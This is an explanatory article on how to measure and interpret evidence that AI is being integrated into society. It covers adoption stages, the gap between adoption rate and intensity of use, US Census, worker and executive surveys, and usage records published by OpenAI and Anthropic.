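# When AI Will Be Widely Integrated into Society, and the Evidence That It Has Begun

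## What it means for AI to be integrated, and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) becomes integrated into society as firms, public institutions and households adopt it in their ordinary work and come to rely on it. Some of this AI is hidden, such as the machine learning inside specialised business software. Most of the current argument is about generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its competitors include Claude and Gemini. Developers also use these systems to build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

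People who say that the world is becoming AI-integrated often treat three claims as one. They claim that integration has already begun and that it will become widespread within decades, and some add that it will reach a given level by a given date, for example that AI will assist in half of all working hours by 2035. Each claim needs different evidence. A survey of what people did last week can show that integration has begun, but not where the growth will stop. Anyone who argues that AI will become widespread needs a reason to expect the growth to continue, perhaps from the history of earlier technologies or from a model of how technologies spread. A dated claim also needs a stated level, a stated population, and a way to check afterwards whether the forecast was right. Someone can consistently believe that integration has begun and will go far without trusting any published date.

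Nobody has settled how much AI a society must use before AI counts as integrated into it. *From the digital data revolution to digital health and digital economy* (2020) describes an end state in which every part of home, work, education and recreation is "fully penetrated by AI". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some writers were using "societal transformation" more loosely, for effects that AI was already having. No country meets the 2020 standard today, but under the looser usage the transformation had begun by 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

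AI integration here means that firms, institutions and households routinely use AI in their ordinary work, up to the point where they depend on it. It is a matter of degree and varies from place to place, so a law firm can use AI heavily while the builder next door does not use it at all.

### Stages of integration

The degree is easier to discuss in stages, each with a sign that an outsider could in principle observe.

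| Stage | What has happened | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People have an AI system available to them | The employer holds paid accounts |
| Occasional use | Some people turn to it now and then | They report at least one use in a stated period |
| Regular use | People use it as a matter of habit | They report using it every working day |
| Reorganised work | The organisation has changed its procedures, staffing or training around AI | Written procedures contain steps that assume AI output |
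| Delegation to AI agents | Agents carry out whole tasks and people review the results | Logs show finished tasks that nobody directed step by step |
| Dependence | The organisation could not withdraw the system without disruption | Work stops or backs up when the system fails |

Access to AI is easy to confuse with use, because purchases leave a clearer record than regular use does. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenAI's records of organisations that pay for its workplace product. Some organisations had a live account but no activity in a given week. The study kept those weeks in the data as zeros, whereas a count of customers would have included the organisations as adopters.

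Reorganised work is harder to see from outside. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for it in the annual reports that large American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the law forbids materially false statements. They extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had a language model score each firm from 1 to 5. A firm scores 1 if it shows no sign of current adoption, 3 if it has put AI into specific products or processes, 4 if it runs AI in production and expects stated financial results from it, and 5 if AI is a core part of its strategy and financial performance and is used throughout the business. This is a much stricter test than asking whether anyone uses a chatbot, but it depends on what companies choose to report. Those that sell AI have a strong incentive to tell investors it is central to their business, while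 those that rely on it in the back office may not mention it.

AI agents change what researchers can observe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, usually ones a user has set in plain language, with much less human oversight or help than a chatbot needs. If an agent does more of a job, the worker may spend less time with AI than before. A survey of working hours could then show AI use falling where workers delegated the most to agents.

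An organisation's dependence on AI has less to do with hours of use than with what it has given up. An office that drafts its letters with ChatGPT will write more slowly if it loses access for a day. A call centre that has let half its staff go and sends most callers to an AI agent cannot rehire those people within hours if the agent fails. Both would say they use AI if asked, and the difference shows only in an outage or in a close look at whether the old staff, skills and software are still there.

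Organisations do not always pass through the stages in order. A bank clerk may depend on fraud-screening software without knowing that it contains machine learning, and so say in a survey that she does not use AI. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, gives this as one reason surveys may underestimate how far AI has spread. Employees also bring in AI tools that their managers have neither bought nor approved.

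### Adoption rate and intensity of use

The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that report any use of AI in a stated period. Intensity of use is how much those adopters use it.

Take an invented firm of 100 workers, each on a 40-hour week. Forty of them use AI, for two hours a week each, so the adoption rate is 40 percent. Between them the firm's workers put in 4,000 hours a week, and AI assists in 80 of those, which is 2 percent. Both figures are correct, and a headline writer could pick either. They are linked by a simple product:

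share of hours assisted = adoption rate × share of each user's hours = 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

Adoption and the share of hours can change independently. If the other 60 workers each start spending six minutes a week with a chatbot, adoption rises to 100 percent, but the share of hours rises only from 2 percent to 2.15. If instead nobody new starts, but the original 40 go from two hours a week to ten, adoption stays at 40 percent and the share of hours rises to 10. The firm has changed far more in the second case, but a survey that measures only whether people use AI would show no change.

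The gap in the invented firm is plausible. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a finding that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. The comparison is rough because one figure counts adults and the other counts work hours, but it is a reason to distrust any claim about integration that rests on an adoption rate alone.

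What a survey shows about AI integration depends heavily on how its question is worded. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, is based on asking employed Americans, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question, from their quarterly Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) of adults aged 18 to 64, sets no minimum amount of use. Someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT for a synonym can answer yes, and so can a programmer who has it open all day. Their tracker also has separate series for use in the last week, the share of work hours in which AI assists, and the time workers save, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

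Hours are also an imperfect measure of intensity. An hour of work "with AI" may include only two minutes of using it, and an agent that runs overnight takes up nobody's working time. Chatterji and colleagues count messages, active users and output tokens (the fragments of text that make up a model's answers). These measures can also give different results, because a request for a long report counts as one message but may produce more tokens than twenty quick questions.

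### Firm-weighted and employment-weighted shares

When the unit is the firm, the share can be firm-weighted, which counts every firm once, or employment-weighted, which counts each firm by the number of people it employs.

A hypothetical town has ten firms. One employs 910 people and the other nine employ ten each, so the town has 1,000 workers. If only the large firm has adopted AI, the firm-weighted adoption rate is 10 percent and the employment-weighted rate is 91 percent. If 200 people at that firm use the system, 20 percent of the town's workers use AI, which neither rate shows. If instead only the nine small firms have adopted AI, the firm-weighted rate is 90 percent and the employment-weighted rate is 9 percent.

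The American economy is nearly as lopsided as the town. According to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms and provide about 27 percent of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent of firms and provide 56 percent of jobs. The largest firms also adopt AI the most, so the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting by employment alone raised the rate in one US Census Bureau survey from 18 percent to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

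The number of firms using AI is the right measure of how many businesses have decided to adopt it. The employment-weighted share seems more relevant to whether AI is spreading through working life, but it counts everyone who works somewhere that uses AI, including cleaners and van drivers who may not use it themselves. Allen treats one such estimate as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The employment-weighted share is therefore evidence about the access stage, and establishing use requires a separate count of the workers who use AI.

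### Capability, adoption and effect

Capability is what an AI system can do, adoption is whether people use it, and effect is what changes as a result, such as output, wages or the number of jobs. People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Test scores are often mistaken for evidence of integration. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects that the exam mainly rewards recalling and applying memorised material, which language models are good at, and gives much less weight to a lawyer's practical skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in controlled tests and in real conditions. Even a perfect test would not show whether a system had been adopted, because a law firm may decline to buy a capable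 system, or buy it and not use it.

Adoption isn't reliable evidence of an effect either. Chatterji and colleagues conclude from earlier research that "initial adoption does not imply effective deployment", because firms have to experiment, invest in other things alongside the technology, and reorganise before they gain much. These other changes also make it hard to attribute effects to AI. Suppose a firm buys an AI system, retrains its staff, redesigns its workflow and ends the year with fewer employees. As Goldschlag observes, the firm itself may be unable to tell whether AI or the accompanying investment caused the reduction, and this gets harder to tell the longer it has used AI.

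Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology through a population over time. It is the sum of many separate decisions to adopt, and it levels off at a ceiling, the saturation level, which may be below 100 percent. A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and factory owners saw its full benefit only after redesigning their factories around it.

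These distinctions matter most for forecasts of human-level AI, which people often treat as forecasts of when AI will be everywhere. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. It asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047. Because respondents were told to set adoption aside, that date does not estimate when AI will be widely used. The 2016 survey gave the same instruction, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) records.

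The same survey asked another group of respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, again telling them to ignore adoption. Their combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. This gap is not a reliable estimate of how long adoption takes, because both questions were meant to exclude adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction, but the researchers also suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations and not when they thought of tasks, or that the preceding questions about truck drivers and surgeons shifted their answers.

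AI could become widespread well before or well after it reaches human level. Office workers can use it for some tasks before it surpasses them at every task, and hospitals, courts or customers may be reluctant to use it even after it does.

One argument holds that the delay after human-level AI would be short, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably also rebuild a firm around itself, and employers who waited would lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people, organisations and institutions adapt at their own speed, that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and that regulation slows the riskiest uses. They expect economic effects to arrive gradually even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. The two sides disagree about how much of the delay comes from shortcomings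 that better AI would remove, and how much comes from people and rules that would still slow adoption. Someone who accepts 2047 for human-level AI still has to take a view on this question before naming a year for widespread adoption.

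## Surveys of workers, households and firms

Surveys are the most direct evidence that AI integration has begun, but US surveys give very different figures. For late 2025, Allen found that 18 percent of firms reported using AI, 41 percent of workers reported using generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms whose executives reported AI adoption. The figures differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count people. The rest of the difference depends on which uses respondents know about and think worth reporting.

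### The Census Bureau's question to firms

The longest-running official series is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. Each panel reports once every 12 weeks for a year. Consecutive results therefore come from different firms, and a small change between them may reflect only the change of panel, so analysts usually average several rounds. Allen counts only about 20,000 answers a round in late 2025, or one in ten of the firms asked. If the firms that don't answer use AI more or less than those that do, the published rates are off by an unknown amount.

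From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". For *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had an AI model chart the Bureau's spreadsheet. In late 2023, between 3 and 5 percent of firms in every size class reported using AI. Allen's growth figures imply that the national rate rose from about 5.7 percent to 9.6 percent in the year to September 2025.

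In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". The first result under the new wording was 17.3 percent.

Almost all of that jump comes from the new wording rather than from growth in AI use. A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements, but no AI to make furniture, could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November without changing anything. At the old pace of 3.9 percentage points a year, the rate would have risen by well under one point in those two months, but it rose by nearly eight. The industry figures fit this explanation. Allen finds that between the two wordings the rate rose by 159 percent (7.5 points) in manufacturing, but by only 47 percent (10.6 points) in professional services. A consultancy sells text and analysis, so its use of AI already counted under the narrow question, while a manufacturer's office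 use mostly did not.

Growth since then is easier to measure because the survey question stayed the same for almost a year. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table from Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to hospitals, lists every national result. The rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent for the fortnight ending 4 October 2026. Averaged over six rounds, so that each panel counts once, it rose from 17.9 percent in the first six to 23.3 percent in the last six, about eight months later. Kent Applied has a commercial interest in the subject, but its table matches the official figure where the two can be compared. Both the table and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) give 19.8 percent for the round that closed on 3 May.

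The Bureau then changed the wording again. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and since 19 October the form has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the first results, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. Firms do not appear to be giving up AI, since the share saying yes among those that gave a definite answer rose slightly, from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. The new name is an obvious possible cause of the extra uncertainty, but nobody has established that it is the cause. In the following round, the share of all firms answering yes was 25.0 percent.

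### Differences by size, industry and business function

Willison's averages over the six rounds to early October 2026 show how use varies with the size of the firm.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI a little more than firms one or two size classes larger. Allen found a stronger pattern under the old survey question and cites research in which younger firms, which are often tiny, were active users. The smallest firms also seem to have adopted AI late. The Census Bureau found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, and in May fewer than 20 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI.

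The high rate among large firms should be discounted somewhat. Allen notes that a company with 5,000 employees can answer yes because of a single team, and AI may matter less to its business than to a two-person design studio that also answers yes.

AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In the spring of 2026 the Census Bureau reported use by 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. At the end of 2025 Allen put use at 33 percent in professional services and 8 percent in hotels and restaurants. Kent Applied puts it at 27.6 percent in health care and social assistance in early October 2026, three points above the national rate. Within that sector, the rate for nursing and residential homes is about half that for doctors' offices and other outpatient care. The Economic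 Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, gives the standard errors of these sector figures as about 1 to 3 points, so small changes, such as the rise in health care from 24.8 to 27.6 percent between two consecutive rounds, could be chance.

Between November 2025 and early 2026, the Bureau also asked firms a longer set of questions about 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and human resources. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the source of the figures of 18 percent of firms and 32 percent weighted by employment, found that about 57 percent of adopters used AI in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI, well above the share among other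 firms.

The same paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function. At least 5 percent of firms must therefore have had employees working with AI while the firm reported no AI use in any business function. Other firms used AI in a business function but not in any worker's tasks.

### What workers report

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) asks workers directly. About 5,000 people answer each wave through Qualtrics, a commercial survey company that recruits respondents online and pays them a little. They are not a random sample and may be unusually comfortable with AI. To address this, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, match the sample to the population by age, education, income and other traits. Respondents' answers on hours, earnings and industry also agree with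 the government's household surveys. The most relevant check is that the rate of ChatGPT use in the RPS is close to that in a survey that recruited people by random postal address and included homes without internet access.

The researchers modelled their main questions on ones the government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, so their results can be compared with those for the personal computer. They publish four series on work.

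| Measure | Early value | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% (near the start of the series) | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.4% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.2% |

The starting quarter affects how fast the growth looks. In the data that Bick and colleagues publish, use for the job fell about two points to 31.0 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024, then rose in every later quarter. With some 3,500 workers in a wave, sampling alone might produce a dip of about that size, so it would be unwise to measure growth from that quarter. The starting quarter also matters for hours saved. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a rise from 1.6 to 2.2 percent,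 but the 1.6 is for the first quarter of 2025, and the series begins one quarter earlier at 1.4.

The two series on hours rest on much rougher answers than the two on users, because respondents choose a range of time. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, a St. Louis Fed analysis of RPS data from 2024, reports that 47 percent of recent users said they spent between 15 and 59 minutes a workday with generative AI. A person who gives that answer and uses AI five days a week spends between 75 minutes and almost five hours a week with it, or 3 to 12 percent of a 40-hour week. The researchers combine such ranges with reported working hours to put bounds on the total.

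*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) explains how the survey measures time saved. People who used AI in the past week report how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and workers who did not use AI that week count as zero. A saving of 2.2 percent comes to about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, or a little over two hours for each person who used AI that week. Users have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, so the series is decent evidence that they think they save some time but weak evidence of how much.

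On this evidence, nearly all the growth in AI-assisted work hours came from new users. The FRED Blog reports that existing users are also relying on AI more heavily, but the averages give little support for this. Allen's figures imply that 26.3 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week in November 2024. If the estimate that AI assisted 4.1 percent of all work hours dates from that wave, AI assisted about 15.6 percent of the average user's hours. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 16.1 percent, which is hardly a change. Bick and colleagues also find that weekly hours per user at work have stayed flat. These averages could still hide growing use among experienced users, because newcomers probably start with light use and pull the average down.

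Gallup polled more than 22,000 American workers in the autumn of 2025. The Utah broadcaster KSL reported that 12 percent used AI daily at work, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half used it at least a few times a year, up from 21 percent in 2023. Allen records that the RPS also found 12 percent using generative AI daily in November 2025. The agreement is reassuring because different organisations drew the samples and worded the questions.

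The Census Bureau also has a household survey, which gives a higher figure than the RPS. According to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, about 55 percent of workers surveyed use AI on the job, most often to look up information or get technical help. That figure covers AI in general, while the RPS covers only generative AI, so the two should differ somewhat.

### Reconciling 18, 41 and 78 percent

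The 78 percent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives. Just over a thousand executives answered its questions about AI in November 2025. Allen thinks the three figures differ mainly because the surveys count different units and draw different samples of firms. Those differences certainly contribute, but breaking down the gap between 18 and 78 percent step by step suggests that the wording of the questions and the choice of respondent matter at least as much.

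| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in a business function, each firm counted once (BTOS) | 18% |
| The same answers, weighted by employment (BTOS) | 32% |
| Firms using large language models, weighted by employment (SBU) | 54% |
| Firms using any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment (SBU) | 78% |

Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. No other weighting could close the rest, because a weighted average cannot exceed its highest component, and the employment-weighted rate was only 60 to 70 percent even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the group with the highest adoption in the Census data. The SBU's figure is high even before weighting, with its executives reporting 69 percent adoption when each firm in the sample counts equally. The sample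 leans towards bigger companies, with 38 percent of responses from firms with fewer than 50 employees against 90 percent in the BTOS, but big companies in the BTOS report adoption far below 69 percent.

Differences in wording explain much of the remaining gap between the two surveys. Executives answering the SBU choose from a list of seven technologies that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, so a factory with robotic welders can count as an AI user even if it has no chatbot. Counting only large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, lowers the SBU figure from 78 percent to 54. The BTOS figure of 32 percent still covers machine learning and voice recognition as well as chatbots, so the gap on large language models alone would be wider than the remaining 22 points.

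The remaining explanations concern the respondents. Allen suggests that businesses in the BTOS may still take the question to mean substantial use, because the Bureau designed it that way. Senior executives may know more about how their firm uses AI than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also be more eager to report heavy use. These explanations have different implications for which survey is more accurate, and the published figures do not distinguish between them.

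The share of workers who use AI, 41 percent in the RPS, should be lower than any employment-weighted share of firms that use it, because that share also counts workers at those firms who never use AI themselves. It is lower than the SBU's 54 percent but higher than the 32 percent in the Census Bureau's BTOS. The RPS figure could not exceed the BTOS figure if both surveys covered the same people and every answer were correct. The populations do differ somewhat, since the RPS includes government employees and people who work alone, while the BTOS covers only businesses with employees. Even so, the gap strongly suggests that many Americans use AI at firms that do not report using it to the Census Bureau.

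Allen doubts that unapproved use by employees is still a major cause of the differences, because executives in the SBU report so much adoption. This is a fair argument about the SBU, whose executives almost certainly know about AI use in their firms, but it doesn't apply to the BTOS. When the Census researchers asked about workers' tasks instead of business functions, the employment-weighted share rose from 32 to 41 percent. The RPS figure is also 41 percent, but both figures could be right only if every employee at those firms used AI. Either the BTOS still misses some use or the RPS overstates it.

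The 18 percent is probably best read as the share of businesses that regard AI as part of how they operate.

### Widespread across occupations, shallow within them

An average of 41 or 45 percent could mean that nearly everyone in some jobs uses AI and nobody does in others. To find out whether this was so, Bick and colleagues added questions about tasks to four waves of the RPS between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents typed in an occupation and saw its ten most important tasks, taken from a federal database of jobs. They ticked the tasks they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

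In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI. The rate was 87 percent among computer and information research scientists, 80 percent among chief executives and 79 percent among software developers. It was 14 percent among janitors, 8 percent among receptionists and 5 percent among animal caretakers.

Only about one occupation in six had more than 70 percent of its workers using AI. In two fifths of occupations, between 20 and 50 percent of workers used it. Rates for single tasks were lower. The highest was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks had rates above 50 percent. A typical software developer uses AI for only some parts of the job, and another developer may use it for different parts.

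The lowest task rates are uncertain because the researchers included any task with at least 20 observations. Several tasks, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, had a measured rate of zero, but a sample of 20 people could easily contain no users even if the true rate were 10 percent. The method also leaves out anything people do beyond their ten main tasks.

Differences in what AI can do explain only part of this pattern. Other researchers have scored occupations by their "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could in principle help with or take over. Depending on the score, exposure accounted for 5 to 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers tended to use AI less than their exposure would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker technical skills or face rules about privacy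 and compliance, and that people with more freedom over how they work have fewer obstacles and more to gain.

The shallow use might be temporary. Workers with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and those whose jobs included a task where AI use is common were more likely to use it for their other tasks. The researchers think people may make a one-off effort to learn AI for something it plainly helps with, then use it in the rest of their work. If so, use within each job should deepen as workers gain experience. Alternatively, some people may like new tools and try them on everything, in which case the enthusiasts have already started and others will follow more slowly. Bick and colleagues found that factors that raise use at work, and are plausibly unrelated to a person's enthusiasm, also predict more use outside work. This suggests that learning plays a role, but hours per user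 have stayed flat, so any deepening has so far been too weak to raise the average.

### Other countries

Survey results vary just as widely outside the United States. *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that an average of 20.3 percent of firms across the OECD's mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average was 52.1 percent. By comparison, 54.6 percent of all firms used cloud computing, a much older technology. AI use was highest in information technology, professional services and finance, and low in construction, transport, hotels and restaurants, a ranking close to the American one.

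*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. These countries may well be ahead of the OECD average, but that is unlikely to explain a more than threefold gap, which resembles the American one between the BTOS and the SBU. A ranking of countries that mixes figures from statistical offices with figures from surveys of executives will therefore mostly reflect differences between questionnaires. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their average use was only an hour and a half a week.

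### Errors in what people report

All these numbers depend on people describing their own behaviour or their firm's, and they can be wrong in either direction.

About one firm in ten answers the BTOS by saying it does not know whether it uses AI, and the published rate in effect treats these firms as non-users. If all of them were using AI, the rate for early October 2026 would be 34.2 percent instead of 24.6 percent. The true rate is presumably somewhere between, and that range is much wider than the change over any few months of the series.

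Workers can also overlook AI inside other software. The RPS gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney (an image generator) as examples, so someone whose only use of AI is accepting sentences suggested by their email program may well answer no. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rate as a lower bound. That seems right for the number of users, and the undercount will probably grow as software makers build AI into products people already have. But undercounting users doesn't make the estimate of hours saved a lower bound, because people who enjoy using a tool can easily overestimate how much time it saves.

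The choice of respondents can matter more than either of these. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had taken the bank's training programme for small businesses. Among them, 86 percent used AI, about four times the rate the Census Bureau finds among small firms. Owners who sign up for a bank's business course are not typical, and the survey is not presented as representative of small businesses in general. Even in this group, only 18 percent of those using AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

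Respondents may also adjust their answers to look good. Allen thinks the direction of this bias has probably changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies were worried about security, and employees had reason to hide their use of it. Executives now face pressure to show that they are using AI. This is a more serious problem for trends than for any single figure, because if people have become more willing to admit to using AI, surveys will overstate how much its use has grown.

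Workers' greater willingness to admit using AI is unlikely to account for most of the rise. The share of workers in the RPS who said they used generative AI for their job rose by 14 percentage points between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026. For candour alone to explain this, about one in five of the workers who said no in 2024 would have to have been hiding their use, in an online questionnaire that their employer had no part in. ChatGPT was already two years old at the end of 2024, and workers had much less reason to hide their use than in its first months.

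## Records kept by AI providers

An AI provider's servers log every message, including those from people who would forget or deny them in a survey. The logs also record what people asked for, which surveys can only approximate. However, the logs cover only that provider's customers, and outsiders see only the statistics the company chooses to publish.

### From conversations to statistics

Providers use AI models to read their records, because staff could not read millions of conversations and customers would object if they tried. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of one million conversations from one week in August 2025. The sample came from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and excluded conversations that the company had flagged as possible safety violations. A Claude model matched each conversation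 to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The researchers inferred the country from the user's internet address and dropped conversations that came through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Figures for a country or task were published only if they rested on at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts, in order to protect privacy. For the more detailed groups of similar requests, the minimum was 500 conversations and 250 accounts. The published figures therefore omit rare uses.

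The matched occupation describes the work and may be unrelated to the user's job. A biology student who asks Claude to fix a program adds to the total for computing occupations. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to its usage records, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4 percent of sessions.

OpenAI's researchers use a similar method. In their study of business customers, Chatterji and colleagues used one classifier to sort messages into 60 kinds of task and another to sort users' job titles by role and seniority. No researcher read individual messages. OpenAI has tested the task classifier against an internal benchmark, but the paper gives no error rate.

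### Businesses that pay for ChatGPT

The study covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. It leaves out personal accounts, other subscription plans and software that companies build on OpenAI's models.

The amount of text these customers received, measured in output tokens, rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold at organisations that were already customers in June, so they accounted for roughly half of the growth.

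This rise can be consistent with the Real-Time Population Survey, even though weekly hours of AI use per worker who uses it have stayed flat there. A customer's total goes up if more of its staff start using ChatGPT or if the model writes longer answers, and neither requires hours per user to rise. Growth also sped up in early 2026 among both old and new customers, from which Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once, beyond the usual growth after adoption. A new model that wrote more per question could have that effect, so the sevenfold rise doesn't necessarily mean that customers did seven times as much work with AI.

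To see which firms adopt first, the researchers matched accounts to the financial records of companies listed in the United States.

| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

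Companies in the top 5 percent of their own industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, so differences between industries alone don't explain the gap. The true difference is probably bigger, because OpenAI included only a random sample of its listed customers to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. Because of this sampling, readers can't use the study to calculate what share of listed companies are customers. Some of the "other" companies may also use a competitor's product.

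Firms that had invested more in their organisation also adopted ChatGPT more often. The measure of this investment was total past selling, general and administrative spending per employee as of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so adoption can't have caused the spending. But with technology and research-heavy sectors excluded, the association was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The association with a similar measure of past research spending held up better. The evidence fits the theory that firms need complementary skills and systems before AI is worth buying, but it's too weak to establish it.

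Larger companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT but used it less per employee. Messages per active user hardly varied with company size, so the difference lies mainly in the share of employees who use it. An employment-weighted adoption rate therefore overstates use most at the largest companies, which also have the most weight in the rate.

Use also varied considerably among workers with the same access. The researchers looked at 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each organisation's adoption. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of weekly users, executives and partners 9 percent, and finance and marketing staff about 5 percent each. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation. Analysts and marketing staff also sent more than average,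 while managers and executives sent fewer.

These figures can't show which roles are most likely to use AI, because the researchers didn't know how many people in each role had access. For example, engineers who made up 11 percent of users would be under-represented if they were 30 percent of staff, but over-represented if they were 5 percent. The classifier also failed to assign a seniority level to about three users in ten. The early-career group includes students, and "student" is the most common title among users whom the classifier labelled as probably not managing anyone, so some of the heavy use by juniors may be university coursework.

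A smaller sample of 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages shows what people used ChatGPT for. In a given week, more than half of the active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Legal questions and market research also reached many users but made up few of the messages. Message counts may therefore understate how much ChatGPT matters to legal work, since a single question about a contract may matter more than a dozen requests to reword an email.

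The logs end with ChatGPT's answer, so they don't show whether anyone used it, whether it saved time or whether the organisation changed how it works. Companies that used ChatGPT most heavily had higher revenue per employee, but this may be because successful companies buy more of it. When other company characteristics were taken into account, the estimated link between earlier revenue per employee and heavier use was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Chatterji and colleagues warn that rapid adoption "should therefore not be equated with immediate productivity transformation". They think most of the necessary experimenting and reorganising is still ahead.

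### Where people use Claude, and for what

The Anthropic Economic Index covers a wider range of people, including those who use Claude at home. To compare countries of different sizes, Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of people aged 15 to 64

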